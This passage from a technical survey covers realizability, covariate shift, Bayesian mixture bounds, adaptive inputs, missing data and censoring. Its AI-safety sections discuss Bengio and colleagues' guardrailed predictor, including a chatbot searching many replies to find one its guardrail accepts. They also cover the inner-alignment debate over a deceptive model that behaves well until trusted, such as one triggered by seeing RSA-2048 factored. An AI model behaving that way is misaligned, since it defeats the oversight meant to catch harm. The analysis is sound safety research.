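where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. If a pixel never varies in training, its weight has a prior variance of only ε, so a test value of 3 adds a variance of 9ε instead of 9. The new prior improved robustness for a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and made both competitive with deep ensembles. It was not a complete cure. The Bayesian average still lost to the MAP network on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, and the convolutional network for digits improved much less until the team added a second purpose-built prior.

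The cancellation at the start of this section also fails under EmpCov, because the prior on θ now depends on the source inputs. Two sources with different inputs can therefore lead to different forecasts even where the likelihoods agree. EmpCov in effect assumes that a feature that did not vary in training does not matter. With ε = 0.0001, the prior standard deviation of that feature's weight is 0.01, so a true weight of 1 lies 100 standard deviations from the mean, compared with one under N(0, 1). The assumption is probably right for noise in the corner of an image, but it is dangerous for a new sign of disease on a lung scan.

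### Networks trained to imitate a posterior

Exact posteriors often take too much computation, so researchers may train a network to produce the forecasts directly. They draw many small problems from a prior and train the network to predict a new outcome from each problem's data. Under squared loss, the best possible network outputs the posterior mean, because this is the average outcome given everything the network receives. But the network's input is a whole dataset together with a new x, and the distribution of these inputs can shift too. A change in p(x) that leaves the exact posterior's formula unchanged may still produce datasets unlike any in the network's training data.

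Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, prove such a failure for a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots. The prompt contains N inputs and their outcomes under an unknown linear relation, followed by one more input, the query, whose outcome the network must predict. The paper shows that, from a suitable starting point, training reaches the lowest expected error this simplified network can achieve. The trained network still predicts well under new relations and some other changes, but not when the distribution of the prompt's inputs changes.

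A case with one input variable and no noise shows why. If y = wx, least squares estimates w as Σxᵢyᵢ/Σxᵢ², and this is exact for any inputs that are not all zero. The simplified transformer in effect computes the average of xᵢyᵢ and multiplies it by a constant learned in training, but it cannot divide by the average of xᵢ². If the inputs have mean 0 and variance λ, the average of xᵢyᵢ in a long prompt is about λw, so the right constant is 1/λ. A network trained with λ = 1 therefore estimates about 4w when a prompt has λ = 4.

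More varied training does not solve this. Suppose half the training prompts have λ = 1 and the other half λ = 4, with the query drawn from the same distribution as the rest of its prompt. The constant with the lowest mean squared error is 17/65, or about 0.26, which gives an estimate of 0.26w for the first group and 1.05w for the second. No single constant is right for both groups, so the simplified network is now misspecified, like a straight line fitted to a parabola. Zhang and colleagues prove that such networks still fail under covariate shift after training on varied input distributions. In their experiments, larger nonlinear transformers were more robust, especially after varied training.

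*Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models* (2023) compares a trained transformer with a posterior mean on regression problems whose coefficients come from a mixture distribution. The transformer coped to some extent when the inputs were half or twice their usual scale, but not with much larger changes. The posterior mean was less sensitive to the scale of the inputs. When the coefficients changed instead, the two methods behaved similarly. We would expect this from the cancellation, because a change in the coefficients makes the prior wrong for both methods, while a change in the inputs does not.

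### A trained predictor and the questions it will receive

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much more ambitious system that relies on the same kind of approximation. The goal is an AI that predicts the world, including the consequences of its own answers, without acquiring goals of its own. A predictor Q would estimate the probability of statements in ordinary language. It would learn to approximate the posterior Pₙ given a fixed dataset of n observations. Most records in the dataset would state only that someone made a claim, and Q would have to estimate whether the claim is true. Training would never reward Q for the effects of its answers.

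The proposal assumes realizability in the Bayesian sense, which means that at least one causal model in the class is correct and the prior gives every model in it positive weight. Bengio and colleagues support this assumption by noting that the models may use language, mathematics and computer code of any length. Their guarantees are relative to Pₙ, and they acknowledge that Pₙ may be wrong if the data are insufficient or the prior is bad. If Pₙ had the flaw that Izmailov and colleagues found, better training would bring Q closer to a bad forecast.

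The central assumption about Q's accuracy is that, as training continues, Q converges to Pₙ on all but a vanishing share of the queries drawn from λₙ, the distribution of queries in deployment. Bengio and colleagues do not prove this assumption. From it they derive "epistemic caution", meaning that it becomes vanishingly rare for Q to be confident on a query when Pₙ is not. For example, the share of queries from λₙ where Q gives a statement a probability above 95% and Pₙ gives it one below 90% would shrink towards zero.

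With perfect training, the choice of λₙ would not matter, because the training objective reaches its minimum only when Q equals Pₙ on every query in the permitted family. With imperfect training, the errors may lie where λₙ has most of its weight. Bengio and colleagues require λₙ to give questions about harm a minimum weight. Suppose this minimum is 1% and Q has a large error on one training query in 10,000. If all these errors concern harm, Q could still be wrong on as many as 1% of the harm queries. The earlier density-ratio bound applies here, with the training queries as the source and the deployment queries as the target.

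The assumption keeps λₙ fixed while Q improves, but an opponent who studies each new version of Q can choose queries on which that version is wrong. Even if Q eventually becomes accurate on every query, this does not limit its error on the worst query at any given stage of training. Bengio and colleagues note that Q may remain overconfident on rare queries, and they exclude adversarial queries from their guarantees.

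Their framework can treat the choice of question as evidence. The model includes a variable for which statement is observed next, so the posterior can account for how someone selected the data. But a query to Q is a request for the probability of y given that x is true, and does not by itself include the fact that someone chose to ask. The surrounding software could add this fact to x. When it queries Q about harm, it may also include a history of past queries.

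The answer may also influence the outcome, as when a price forecast moves the market. Then p(y|x) depends on the forecast, so it is no longer the fixed relation that covariate shift requires. Bengio and colleagues have the software look for a probability that Q would still give after taking into account that this probability will be published. There may be several such values, or none.

Their main safety theorem does not depend on the assumption about λₙ. It concerns a guardrail that withholds an answer if Q estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by at least a set amount. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with this guardrail, its deployment would raise the risk of harm too much according to Pₙ. The theorem says:

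probability that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Before training, predictors can be grouped by their loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any such group, and C limits how much training can increase the share within a group. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and training does not reward coordinating them. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of predictors make each error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and the theorem does not assume independence.

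This argument also depends on who chooses the queries. Suppose a predictor misjudges a random 1% of harmful replies. A chatbot that can try 500 harmful replies at each turn has a 99% chance of finding one that the guardrail accepts, so it can exploit the predictor's errors even though they are uncoordinated. If Pₙ accounts for such a search, many ordinary, slightly inaccurate predictors count as dangerous, and R may no longer be small.

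## Inputs that are not independent draws

Many of the guarantees in the earlier sections require inputs to be independent draws from a fixed distribution. In practice, inputs often depend on earlier results. A chatbot may reword a harmful reply until a guardrail accepts it, a spammer may rewrite an email that the filter caught, and a doctor may decide whom to test next after seeing the last result.

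The proof that the Bayes predictor is best under every input distribution does not require independent draws, because it compares predictions at each input separately and involves no sampling. The density-ratio bound does not require them either, because it relates the source and target errors of a fixed hypothesis. But the sample sizes derived from that bound are valid only for independent draws, because the derivation multiplies the probabilities of getting each case right. If a clinic enters the same patient in its records 1,000 times, the 999 repeats add no information. Rejectron, testable learning and the maximum-likelihood theorem of Ge and colleagues also assume independent samples.

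The Bayesian formula needs less. If each input may depend on everything before it, the probability of the whole record is:

Πᵢ p(xᵢ | past, φ) p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

If whoever picks the inputs knows nothing about θ beyond the record, the first factor does not contain θ and cancels as before, so the posterior is the same as for independent inputs. However, the posterior may never concentrate on the true θ if the chosen inputs do not distinguish it from other values.

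### Maximum likelihood when the past determines the next input

In linear regression with normal noise, maximum likelihood is least squares. If all the inputs are fixed in advance, the variance of each estimated coefficient is at most the noise variance divided by λ_min, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ. This eigenvalue measures how much information the inputs give about the least explored direction. If it grows without limit, the estimates converge to the truth.

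Adaptive inputs require slightly more. Lai and Wei proved in 1982 that least squares converges to the true coefficients with probability 1 if λ_min grows without limit and

ln(λ_max) / λ_min → 0

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. The noise must have mean zero given the past, and its conditional moments of some order above 2 must stay bounded. Since λ_max usually grows in proportion to n, the condition says that information about the least explored direction must grow faster than ln n. This is a mild requirement, because ln n is only 13.8 after a million cases.

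An example that narrowly fails the condition shows why it matters. Suppose y is a linear function of x plus noise of variance 1, and someone who knows the true line sets each new input to the average of the past inputs plus the average of the past noise. When the past noise is positive on average, the new input is above the past average, but its own noise still has mean zero. Higher inputs therefore tend to come with lower noise than the earlier inputs had, which pulls the estimated slope down. The estimate converges to the true slope minus 1. Here λ_min grows without limit, but only like ln n.

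The fitted line predicts well on the inputs that this procedure generates because they cluster around a single value, where the line has the right height. After a million cases, their squared distances from their mean add up to only about 13, compared with about a million for independent inputs of variance 1. If the inputs then shift one unit away from that value, the predictions are off by 1. This error persists even with a well-specified model and unlimited data because of how the inputs were chosen.

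Ordinary adaptive experiments are safer, because the experimenter does not know the noise and usually wants to spread the inputs out. The adaptive Wynn algorithm, for example, chooses each new input to be as informative as possible given the current estimate. *Convergence of least squares estimators in the adaptive Wynn algorithm* (2019) proves that least squares then converges to the true parameters in nonlinear regression under a condition called saturated identifiability. Roughly, if the model has *p* parameters, the mean outcomes at any *p* distinct inputs must determine them. The result holds even if the algorithm uses some other estimator to choose the inputs. *A p-step-ahead sequential adaptive algorithm for D-optimal nonlinear regression design* (2023) extends it to a procedure that chooses several inputs at a time.

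### The mixture bound

A Bayesian learner has a guarantee that holds for every sequence of inputs. In each round t, an input xₜ arrives, the learner forecasts the outcome with its posterior predictive qₜ, and then it sees yₜ. Let wₕ be the prior weight of hypothesis h and pₕ(y|x) the probabilities that h gives. Multiplying together the learner's forecasts for the outcomes that occurred gives:

q₁(y₁) × ... × qₙ(yₙ) = Σₕ wₕ Πₜ pₕ(yₜ|xₜ)

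The sum has no negative terms, so it is at least as large as the single term for the truth, which is the truth's prior weight w times the probability it gives to all the outcomes. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives:

learner's total log loss ≤ truth's total log loss + ln(1/w)

The total expected excess log loss over any number of rounds is therefore at most ln(1/w). If w = 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, the bound is 20 ln 2, or 13.9 nats (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms).

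This permits few bad forecasts. If the true outcome is certain and the learner gives it a probability of 1% or less, the loss is at least ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, so this can happen at most three times. Smaller errors can happen more often. For yes-or-no outcomes, a forecast that differs from the true probability by d adds at least 2d² nats of expected excess loss, so the expected number of rounds with an error of 10 percentage points or more is at most 693.

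The derivation does not restrict how the inputs arise. They may depend on past outcomes and forecasts, and the person choosing them may know which hypothesis is true. But the expected version requires each outcome to still follow the true p(y|x) after the input is chosen. This fails, for example, if someone sees how a coin has landed and asks for a forecast only when it shows heads. The learner must also see each outcome before making its next forecast.

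### Counting mistakes

A similar argument applies when one hypothesis makes no errors. With 2²⁰ hypotheses, the learner can predict by majority vote among those that have been right so far. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the remaining hypotheses are wrong, and the learner discards them. After 20 mistakes only the error-free hypothesis can remain, so the learner makes at most 20 mistakes, whatever the inputs are.

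A learner that follows a single hypothesis until it fails has a much weaker guarantee. It can make over a million mistakes if each of the other 1,048,575 hypotheses is wrong in just one round and the learner is following it in that round. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives typical error bounds of order ln(1/w) for Bayesian averaging and 1/w for following the most probable hypothesis.

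An infinite class may have no mistake bound, even when it is easy to learn from independent draws. One example is the class of thresholds on [0, 1], which predict 1 below the cut-off and 0 above it. With independent draws, a learner can place its cut-off at the largest input seen with outcome 1. Its error exceeds 1% only if no case landed in the 1% of the distribution just below the true cut-off. With 300 cases, the probability of that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

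An opponent who chooses both the inputs and the outcomes can force the learner to make a mistake in every round. The opponent first asks about 0.5 and declares the learner's prediction wrong. If the learner predicted 1, the cut-off must lie below 0.5, so the opponent asks about 0.25 next, and so on. After t rounds, every cut-off in an interval of length 2⁻ᵗ still fits all the outcomes, so the problem remains realizable. Even if the opponent draws the cut-off at random beforehand, it can always ask about the midpoint of the remaining interval. Each outcome is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, so any learner errs half the time on average.

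If the cut-off must be one of 2²⁰ evenly spaced values, the opponent can force at most 20 mistakes. A bound on mistakes under arbitrary inputs therefore depends on the prior weight of the truth or on some other limit on the class, and a low VC dimension is not enough to guarantee one.

### When the errors come

The mixture bound limits the total excess loss but not when it occurs. Suppose a false hypothesis has nearly all the prior weight and the true one has 2⁻²⁰. If the two agree on every input for a million rounds, the learner's excess loss is zero and its weights never change. If an input then arrives on which they disagree completely, the learner gives the true outcome a probability of about one in a million and loses 13.9 nats on that round. All of the excess loss occurs when the inputs change, although it averages only 0.000014 nats per round over the whole period.

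The loss may also be spread over time. Suppose the truth consists of 20 independent yes-or-no facts, each about a different kind of input, and the prior gives each answer probability 1/2. The truth again has weight 2⁻²⁰, and the learner loses ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats the first time it meets each kind of input. Whoever controls the inputs decides whether those losses come in the first 20 rounds or over 20 years.

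Independent draws remove much of this freedom. If the inputs are all drawn independently from one distribution, a learner can stop after n rounds and pick one of its n forecasting rules at random. Its expected excess loss on a new input from the same distribution is then at most ln(1/w)/n, which is 0.01 nats for w = 2⁻²⁰ and n = 1,386. The bound holds because the learner used each rule on a fresh draw from that distribution. When inputs are not drawn this way, a long run of good forecasts is weak evidence that the learner will forecast well on an unfamiliar input.

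### A false hypothesis with more weight than the truth

Alignment researchers have debated an adversarial version of this problem under the name "inner alignment". The worry is that training selects a model, often called a mesa-optimizer, that itself pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. Such a model could predict correctly until it is trusted, then make an error when doing so would most further its goal. In statistical terms, the model is a false hypothesis that has more prior weight than the truth and fits all the data so far.

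*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, an online post announcing the paper by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, led to a long argument about whether realizability helps here. Evan Hubinger, who coined the term "inner alignment", argued that it hardly does, because training a neural network resembles a search for the single most probable hypothesis. If a deceptive model behaves the same as a correct one in training and is easier to find, he argued, having the correct model in the class does not help.

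Vanessa Kosoy replied that realizability, for a Bayesian, means the guarantees scale with the truth's prior weight, so one can reason as if the true environment had been drawn from the prior. She proposed training a predictor on many artificial environments drawn from the prior and rewarding it for declining to predict when unsure. The real world would then be one more draw, and the predictor could not tell that training was over. Hubinger objected that any competitive system would have access to facts that reveal whether it is still in training. His example was RSA-2048, a large number that nobody is known to have factored. A model could behave well until it sees the factors, and no one can produce them during training. Kosoy took this as a doubt about realizability. Hubinger agreed that this was the difficulty under her definition, and questioned whether the assumption could hold in practice.

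How much realizability helps in Kosoy's argument depends entirely on w, the prior probability of the true environment. If a predictor fails with probability f on average over environments drawn from the prior, it fails in the true environment with probability at most f/w, because the true environment contributes w times its own failure probability to the average. If w = 2⁻²⁰, guaranteeing a failure probability of at most 1% in the true environment requires f to be below about 10⁻⁸. Confirming this at 95% confidence takes about 300 million test environments without a failure. With a much smaller w, testing would be infeasible.

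Paul Christiano guessed in the same discussion that a correct model of a human has a prior weight below 2 to the power −10¹⁴, which would make even the logarithmic bound about 7 × 10¹³ nats. Michael Cohen, who wrote the post, expected ordinary data to use up most of this bound quickly, since most of the hypotheses with more weight than the truth would mispredict even a paragraph of ordinary text. The problem becomes hard once the remaining wrong hypotheses all predict well except at rare moments.

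### Asking instead of guessing

A learner that may ask for the answer can avoid some mistakes, but it may need far more questions than the number of mistakes it would otherwise make. Christiano gave an example with N hypotheses about what a person would do, one of them true, and N decisions, one per day. On one unknown day, all the false hypotheses predict the same disastrous action. On every other day, exactly one false hypothesis fails to predict the right action. Each day the learner sees one hypothesis disagree with all the rest and cannot tell whether that hypothesis is the true one. Majority vote makes only one mistake, the disastrous one. To be sure of avoiding it, the learner may need up to N questions, which is about a million when the true hypothesis has weight 2⁻²⁰.

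Kosoy sketched a way to ask less often. Assume that the truth has prior weight at least δ and that the dangerous hypotheses have a total weight of at most ε. The learner adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses behind each of two answers. It gives an answer only if that answer leads by more than ε or has no opposition, and otherwise asks. While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, each question removes about half of it. After that, each question removes at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more. The number of questions is therefore of the order of:

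log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ

With δ = 2⁻²⁰ and ε = 2⁻¹⁰, this is about 1,034. The sketch assumes that every hypothesis is deterministic and that any predictor built only from harmless hypotheses is safe. Earlier in the discussion, Kosoy herself pointed out that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless hypothesis.

Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions in the deterministic case, but thought that ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He argued that if a model takes a trillion bits to describe, a dangerous one could easily be 100 bits shorter than the intended one. Cohen thought that the dangerous model would usually be longer, because it has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a short program can generate a longer one and then run it, so a part of a program can be longer than the whole when written out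 separately. Neither had a proof, and the number of questions needed depends on who is right.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's own method allows the demonstrator to act randomly. Their learner imitates the demonstrator and keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator's behaviour, which it updates only on the demonstrator's own actions. In each round, the leading models are those whose posterior weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models at least as probable. The learner takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model gives it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If one leading model gives "left" 70% and "right" 30%, and the only other gives each 50%, the learner goes left with probability 50%, goes right with probability 30%, and asks the demonstrator with probability 20%.

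The method works only if the true model stays in the leading set. While the demonstrator follows the true model, the expected reciprocal of that model's posterior weight never rises. The model's initial weight is w, so the probability that its weight ever falls below α is at most α/w. With w = 2⁻²⁰ and α = 2⁻²⁷, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 99.2%. The argument holds for any sequence of situations, including those caused by the learner's own actions.

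That last feature matters because an imitator's actions can change its later inputs. A learner that drifts slightly off the road sees views that a good driver never does. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier result for a learner that trains only on the demonstrator's situations and errs on a share ε of them. When it then acts alone for T steps, the bound on its error grows like T²ε, because one mistake can lead to situations where it makes more. Their own learner keeps asking the demonstrator instead of ending its training, and they prove that its probability of asking tends towards zero.

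The proved bounds are much too loose to use. For two actions and the values of w and α above, the bound on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is about 10³². The paper also proves that events which are very unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the learner. But with the same values and 1,000 steps, the bound on the learner's probability falls below 100% only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below about e^(−5 × 10¹²). Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and are unsure whether it can be improved.

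A small simulation gave far better results than the theorems guarantee. The learner had 531,441 models of a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it averaged about 487 queries per run, for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. The models differed in simple ways and none was built to mislead, so the simulation does not test the case that worried Christiano.

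It is also unclear how to apply the method to neural networks. Hubinger pointed out that networks from the same training process tend to make similar errors, so several of them may agree and all be wrong. Cohen claimed a solution only for idealised Bayesian reasoning.

### Bounding the chance of harm

A learner that cannot ask questions may still be able to reject harmful actions. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio proposes rejecting an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that it would cause major harm. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, this rule rejects every action that the true hypothesis predicts would cause major harm, even when most of the others predict otherwise. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a bound in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They multiply each theory's posterior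 weight by the probability of harm it predicts, and call the theory with the highest product "cautious".

Suppose first that the observations are independent draws, that the prior covers a countable set of distinct theories, and that the true theory has positive prior weight. The true theory then eventually has the highest posterior weight and keeps it. From then on, the cautious theory has no more weight than the true one, but its product of weight and predicted probability of harm is at least as high. Its predicted probability of harm is therefore an upper bound on the true probability. The theorem does not establish when the true theory reaches the highest weight.

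With dependent observations, the truth may never take the lead, and Bengio and colleagues treat this case separately. The argument about the leading set shows what is still possible. With probability at least 1 − δ, the truth's posterior weight never falls below δw. At every time, therefore:

true probability of harm ≤ (highest product) / (δw)

With w = 2⁻²⁰ and δ = 1%, keeping the right-hand side below 1% requires the highest product to be below about 10⁻¹⁰. A theory with a posterior weight of one in a billion could then block an action by predicting that harm is certain. Raising the threshold allows more actions but weakens the guarantee, a trade-off that Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

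In practice, a neural network would have to approximate the posterior, and Bengio regards missing hypotheses as the most serious kind of error. Giving a false hypothesis too much probability only makes the network too cautious, but missing a true one removes the guarantee. Sampling from the network will rarely reveal the gap, because the missing hypothesis has almost no probability under it. He suggests searching for missing hypotheses and including the theories that people have already written down.

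### When the truth has no prior weight

If w = 0, the mixture bound is infinite, but the learner may still do well. In the clinic example, a uniform prior over the chance of pneumonia in each group gives the exact truth zero weight. For a single group, the learner's probability for a record with k cases of pneumonia among n patients is 1 / [(n + 1) C(n, k)], where C(n, k) is the number of ways to arrange the k cases. No single chance of pneumonia can give the record a probability above 1/C(n, k), so the excess loss is at most ln(n + 1), or 13.8 nats after a million patients. With four groups, the limits add up regardless of the order in which patients arrive, and the total for 1,000 patients is at most 22.1 nats.

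A uniform prior over the cut-offs of a threshold also gives the truth no weight, but an opponent who always asks about the midpoint of the remaining interval makes the learner lose ln 2 in every round. So the loss can grow slowly or in proportion to the number of rounds when the prior gives the truth no weight.

*Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2016) studies how far a good prior can help when outcomes come from a finite set and may depend on each other in any way. In the realizable case, the true source belongs to a set C of possible sources, which can be arbitrary. The paper proves that some mixture of countably many members of C then achieves the best possible worst-case average loss in the long run. Since C may be uncountable, this mixture can give no weight to most of the possible sources.

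Ryabko (2019), in *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, adds a finite-time bound. For any predictor, some mixture of this kind has a total expected loss after n outcomes that exceeds the predictor's by at most 8 log₂ n bits plus a smaller term, whichever member of C is true. For n = 1,000, the main term is about 80 bits. The theorem shows that a suitable prior exists, but it does not guarantee this bound for other priors.

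In the non-realizable case, the source may lie outside C, and the aim is to do nearly as well as the best member of C. The mixture bound still helps if the prior gives that member positive weight, since its derivation works for any hypothesis and any outcomes:

learner's total log loss ≤ h's total log loss + ln(1/wₕ)

With countably many hypotheses, the learner can give each one some weight. But Ryabko constructs an uncountable C for which every Bayesian mixture has a total shortfall proportional to n, while another predictor's average shortfall tends to zero. He recommends choosing a model large enough to include the true source, even if this makes some loss unavoidable. For instance, if a process changes abruptly at unpredictable times, the model should allow any pattern of changes.

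Following this advice can make the model too broad for a useful guarantee. A model that allows every sequence of yes-or-no outcomes certainly contains the truth, but no predictor can then guarantee an average loss below one bit per outcome, which is the loss from always giving both outcomes probability one half. Ryabko's sequences also have no separate inputs. If the sequence includes the inputs, the true source in his sense includes the process that generates them, whereas the mixture bound for p(y|x) requires no model of the inputs.

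Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy helped develop, is meant to keep the unpredictable parts of the world out of the model. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the learner chooses the action whose worst expected result within the set is best. A hypothesis might give old patients with a fever a 50–70% chance of pneumonia and leave everything about other patients open. The true distribution only has to lie in one of the sets. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy suggested that such hypotheses could describe just the parts of the world that a computer has the resources to model, but acknowledged that some details remained to be worked out. Christiano was uncertain whether this would work. However, the learner then has no single probability for an outcome that the set leaves open.

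### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can affect the future in two ways, and the mixture bound covers only one. If a clinic becomes known for accurate diagnoses and attracts sicker patients, its forecasts have changed p(x) but not p(y|x), and the bound holds. If a forecast leads a doctor to treat a patient, it may change that patient's outcome. Perdomo and co-authors named the second case performative prediction in 2020.

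Suppose old patients with a fever have a 60% chance of developing pneumonia if untreated and a 10% chance if treated early, and the doctor treats whenever the forecast is at least 50%. Any forecast of at least 50% makes the chance 10%, and any lower forecast makes it 60%, so no forecast is correct. A learner that keeps updating a uniform prior on this group's outcomes eventually forecasts almost exactly 50% for everyone. About a fifth of the patients are then treated and have a 10% chance, while the others have a 60% chance. The forecast matches the overall share of cases but is wrong for every patient. Compared with someone who knows each patient's actual chance, the learner loses about 0.09 nats per patient, which adds up to 13.9 nats after about 155 patients and keeps growing.

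If the response to a forecast is milder, a correct forecast can exist. For example, if forecasting a probability z changes the actual probability to 0.6 − 0.5z, a forecast of 40% is correct. A clinic that starts at 60% and repeatedly replaces its forecast with the rate it then observes gets 30%, 45%, 37.5% and so on, approaching 40%. If the response were stronger than one for one, each correction would overshoot the correct forecast by more than the last.

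In the treatment example, the clinic can restore a fixed relation by recording the treatment as an input. The learner then forecasts 60% without treatment and 10% with it, and both forecasts remain correct whatever the doctor decides. This works because the forecast affects the patient only through the treatment. If patients also change their behaviour when they hear the forecast, it must also be an input, and the learner again needs a forecast that remains true once the patient has heard it.

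## Outcomes that are missing or censored

The mixture bound assumes that the learner sees the outcome of every forecast. But a bank never finds out whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid, and a five-year medical study ends before its healthiest patients die. Whether a learner can still find the true p(y|x) depends on why the outcomes are missing.

### Selection by input and selection by outcome

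Let s = 1 if a case enters the records together with its outcome, and s = 0 otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the records show this relation:

p(y|x, s=1) = p(y|x) × P(s=1|x, y) / P(s=1|x)

If the chance of entering the records depends only on x, the last two probabilities are equal and the records show the true relation. Only the mix of inputs differs, so this is covariate shift. *Learning under Differing Training and Test Distributions* (Bickel, 2009) gives the example of doctors who select patients for a clinical study by their features, before anyone knows the outcomes. The density ratio is then proportional to 1/P(s=1|x), and a learner with a misspecified model can use it to weight the recorded cases. Estimating these weights requires the inputs of the cases left out, but not their outcomes.

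Selection by outcome changes the relation between inputs and outcomes in the records. Suppose half the borrowers with input x repay, and that repayers enter the records with probability 0.9 and defaulters with probability 0.3. The records then contain 45% of these borrowers as repayers and 15% as defaulters, so 75% of the recorded borrowers repaid. More records would only make the learner more certain of the wrong figure. A bank that knew the two probabilities could correct it, because this selection always multiplies the odds of repayment by 0.9/0.3 = 3. But the bank can't work out the two probabilities from the records alone. If 75% of borrowers repaid and everyone had a 60% chance of entering the records, the records would look the same.

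Selection can depend on the outcome even if nobody has seen the outcome yet. Bickel's typical case is credit scoring, where a bank has outcomes only for the customers it lent to. Suppose half the applicants with inputs x are reliable and repay 80% of the time, while the other half repay 20% of the time. If a loan officer can tell them apart in an interview and lends only to the reliable ones, 80% of the borrowers at x repay, although the rate among all applicants at x would be 50%. The officer's impression is a hidden cause of selection because it is not among the learner's inputs.

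### When the learner can ignore the missing outcomes

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, gave general conditions under which a learner can leave the selection process out of its calculations. Let θ describe the relation between input and outcome, and ψ the process that decides which outcomes go missing. Leaving the inputs out of the notation, the probability of everything the learner sees is:

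p(y_obs, s | θ, ψ) = Σ p(y_obs, y_mis | θ) p(s | y_obs, y_mis, ψ)

where the sum runs over the possible values of the missing outcomes, y_mis. The outcomes are "missing at random" if the last factor is the same for all those values. It then moves outside the sum:

p(y_obs, s | θ, ψ) = p(s | y_obs, ψ) p(y_obs | θ)

Rubin's other condition is that θ and ψ are "distinct". For a Bayesian learner, this means their priors are independent. The factor containing ψ then cancels from the posterior on θ, just as the input distribution did earlier. Rubin describes these two conditions as the weakest general ones under which ignoring the process always gives correct likelihood or Bayesian inferences. Methods that judge an estimate by how it would vary over repeated samples need a further condition, which he calls "observed at random".

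Despite its name, "missing at random" allows selection to depend on outcomes, as long as those outcomes are recorded. Suppose half of a bank's borrowers repay any loan with probability 90% and the other half with probability 30%, and the bank gives a second loan only to those who repaid the first. The repayment rate is 60% on first loans and 75% on second loans. A model in which each borrower has the same chance of repaying both loans can correctly infer that 60% of all borrowers would have repaid a second loan. If someone deletes the outcomes of the first loans, the missing second outcomes are no longer missing at random, and the learner can compute only the 75% rate.

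Without these conditions, the learner also has to model the selection. Little, Rubin and Zangeneh (2017) warn in *Conditions for ignoring the missing-data mechanism in likelihood inferences for parameter subsets* that this can be difficult and that the data often contain little information about the parameters of such a model.

### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman developed the best-known model of this kind in the 1970s. One of its standard uses is to study the wages that people could earn, when the data include wages only for people who work. The model has two equations:

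wage offer: y = β·x + u

the person works if: γ·z + v > 0

Here x contains the inputs that affect wages and z those that affect whether someone works. The unobserved terms u and v are jointly normal with correlation ρ, u has standard deviation σ, and v has standard deviation 1. The average wage among people who work is then:

E[y | x, z, works] = β·x + ρσ λ(γ·z), with λ(c) = φ(c)/Φ(c)

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. If ρ is positive, people with unusually good wage offers are more likely to work, so recorded wages are too high. The excess is largest in groups where few people work.

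Suppose ρ = 0.5 and σ = £10, and a training course raises the average wage offer by £5 and the share of people who work from 50% to 84%. The excess falls from £3.99 to £1.44, so the average recorded wage rises by only £2.45. A regression on workers alone would therefore underestimate the course's effect on the average wage offer by about half.

Heckman's method first estimates γ from everyone, including people who do not work. It then computes λ for each worker and adds it to the wage regression as another input. The method requires both equations to have the right form and the unobserved terms to be jointly normal. In practice, it also needs something in z that is not in x, such as a local childcare cost that affects whether someone works but not what they could earn. Without such a variable, only the curvature of λ separates the selection effect from the effect of x on wages, and λ is almost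 a straight line over much of its range. Realizability therefore has to cover the selection process too, because a learner with the right wage equation can still get the wrong answer if its equation for who works is wrong.

### Lifetimes that outlast the study

Censoring hides part of an outcome. Suppose an insect's lifetime is exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 weeks, so the risk of death is the same in every week of life. A researcher watches 1,000 of these insects for 5 weeks. On average, 393 die, after a mean of 2.3 weeks, and 607 survive. The researcher knows only that the survivors' lifetimes exceed 5 weeks. The total time lived by all the insects during the study is about 902 + 3,033 = 3,935 weeks.

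| Method | Calculation | Estimated mean lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Average the observed deaths | 902 / 393 | 2.3 weeks |
| Count survivors as dying at week 5 | 3,935 / 1,000 | 3.9 weeks |
| Divide total time at risk by deaths | 3,935 / 393 | 10.0 weeks |

The top method selects by outcome, because an insect counts only if its lifetime is short. The middle method gives every survivor too short a life. The bottom one follows from the likelihood. If the death rate is r per week, an insect that dies at time t contributes the density r e^(−rt), and an insect still alive at week 5 contributes the probability of surviving that long, e^(−5r). With d deaths and a total time at risk of T, the product over all insects is:

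L(r) = r^d e^(−rT)

Its logarithm is d ln r − rT, which has slope d/r − T. The slope is zero at r = d/T, so the estimated mean lifetime is T/d. Censoring adds no bias in large samples, but it raises the standard error to about 0.50 weeks, from the 0.32 that the researcher would get by watching every insect until it died.

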